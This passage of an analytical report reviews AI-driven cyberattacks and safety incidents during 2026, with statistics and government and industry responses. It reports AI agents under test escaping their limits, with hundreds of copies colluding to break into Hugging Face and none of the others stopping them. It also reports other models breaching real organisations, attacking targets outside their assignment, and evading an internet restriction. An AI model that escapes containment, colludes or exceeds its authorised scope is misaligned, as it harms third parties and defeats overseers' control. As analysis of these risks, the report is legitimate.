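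VulnCheck and Google track different attacks, and their counts for 2026 will rise because evidence of an attack often surfaces long after it happens. But both found that attacks grew more slowly than the supply of flaws, so a shortage of flaws can't have been the main limit for most criminals. They also need a victim worth attacking and a way to make money, and old methods still worked well.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen attackers use AI, but has never seen AI enable a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses. The security company Recorded Future (2026) likewise found that in the first half of 2026 AI mostly added to attackers' existing methods. Google did catch criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believes they built with AI and meant to use on a large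 scale, and it may have stopped them before they could do so (Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*).

The British centre helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of them as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The year before, it helped with 429 and classed 204 as nationally significant, according to its own review. The drop counts against a sudden national surge in incidents, but it isn't good evidence that Britain became safer, because the centre may have sorted incidents differently or heard about fewer of them.

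Financial losses would be the best measure, but the available totals are too rough to show a change within one year. Anthropic cites about $500 billion a year worldwide, and the British centre puts the cost to British organisations at almost $20 billion (Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*). The centre's head, Richard Horne, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. A week earlier, governments and companies had rushed to install updates after researchers using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

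### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their intended limits and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible.

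METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test would score them. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and their aim was narrow. This fits Yudkowsky's worry that a system can seek access and resources to pursue almost any goal.

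It also weakens the hope that many AIs will keep one another in check. These agents were very similar and had the same task, so they were a poor test of rivalry between different systems. But companies commonly run many copies of one model, and here hundreds of copies cooperated in the attack, while the 500 or so that stayed out didn't prevent it.

People noticed, and both companies survived to respond. Anthropic took longer to detect its own failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

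Newer models did not behave better by default either. In September, The Next Web reported on a British test of GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment, without anyone asking it to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How companies and governments responded

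The response was large by the standards of the industry, and nearly all of it was voluntary.

| Response | How long it took | Binding? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | In place when it announced the model on 7 April | No | Looser limits still applied in October |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training | Announced 18 August, 29 days after it traced the attack | No | Two weeks, though one large run waited until 28 August |
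| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | Within five days of a new incident on 20 September | No | Until OpenAI is confident of added safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Before its planned October release | No | OpenAI dropped the October date |
| White House accord | 11 weeks after the attack | No | Too recent to judge |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | Not yet in force |

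Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview were the only response that came before any known harm. It gave the model to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software first. The head start over other developers was short, because by May GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on the 32-step test. In October Anthropic eased the limits rather than dropping them, opening three levels of access to security professionals who qualify.

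OpenAI's first pause didn't solve its problem. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced the much wider pause. Days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had been about to sell the model, so it gave up revenue by shelving it. Its second response was faster and broader than its first, as one would hope if the company was learning.

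On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors.

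Companies can also withdraw promises of this kind. In February, months before the attack, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In this case competition weakened a check on powerful AI, although it can also restrain powerful companies.

Donald Trump at first rejected new guardrails, but on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that he called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Five days after the signing, he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a government force on AI.

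Binding law moved more slowly, and not always towards tighter control. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with fines if they don't. Legislators passed it before the Hugging Face attack, but it gives officials a power they will still have when public attention moves on. In July, the European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The British government's September plans included no bill on the most advanced AI. The government did put £60 million into a national Cyber Shield and £70 million into a centre that looks for vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

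### Strained, with repair still behind

AI did not break the balance in 2026, if breaking it means attackers overwhelming defenders across the economy. Attackers exploited more flaws, often sooner, but they left the great majority alone, and companies and public services mostly kept running. The balance had not been restored, though, because the backlog of unrepaired flaws was still growing in November. While it grows, defenders partly depend on attackers being too few or too busy to exploit those flaws.

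The balance inside the AI companies looks worse. Their safeguards were supposed to keep AI agents within limits during testing and training, but OpenAI's failed in July and again in September. People corrected each failure before it caused a disaster, though the corrections depended on executives choosing to give up time and money.

The main reason to doubt that this will keep working is the delay before institutions respond. If the length of hacking task AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 1.5-fold in the 11 weeks between the attack and the White House accord, and about 2.3-fold by the time New York's law takes effect. Institutions can probably tolerate delays this long if each failure is no worse than the Hugging Face incident. They would need to act much sooner if a single failure could disable the systems people use to respond.
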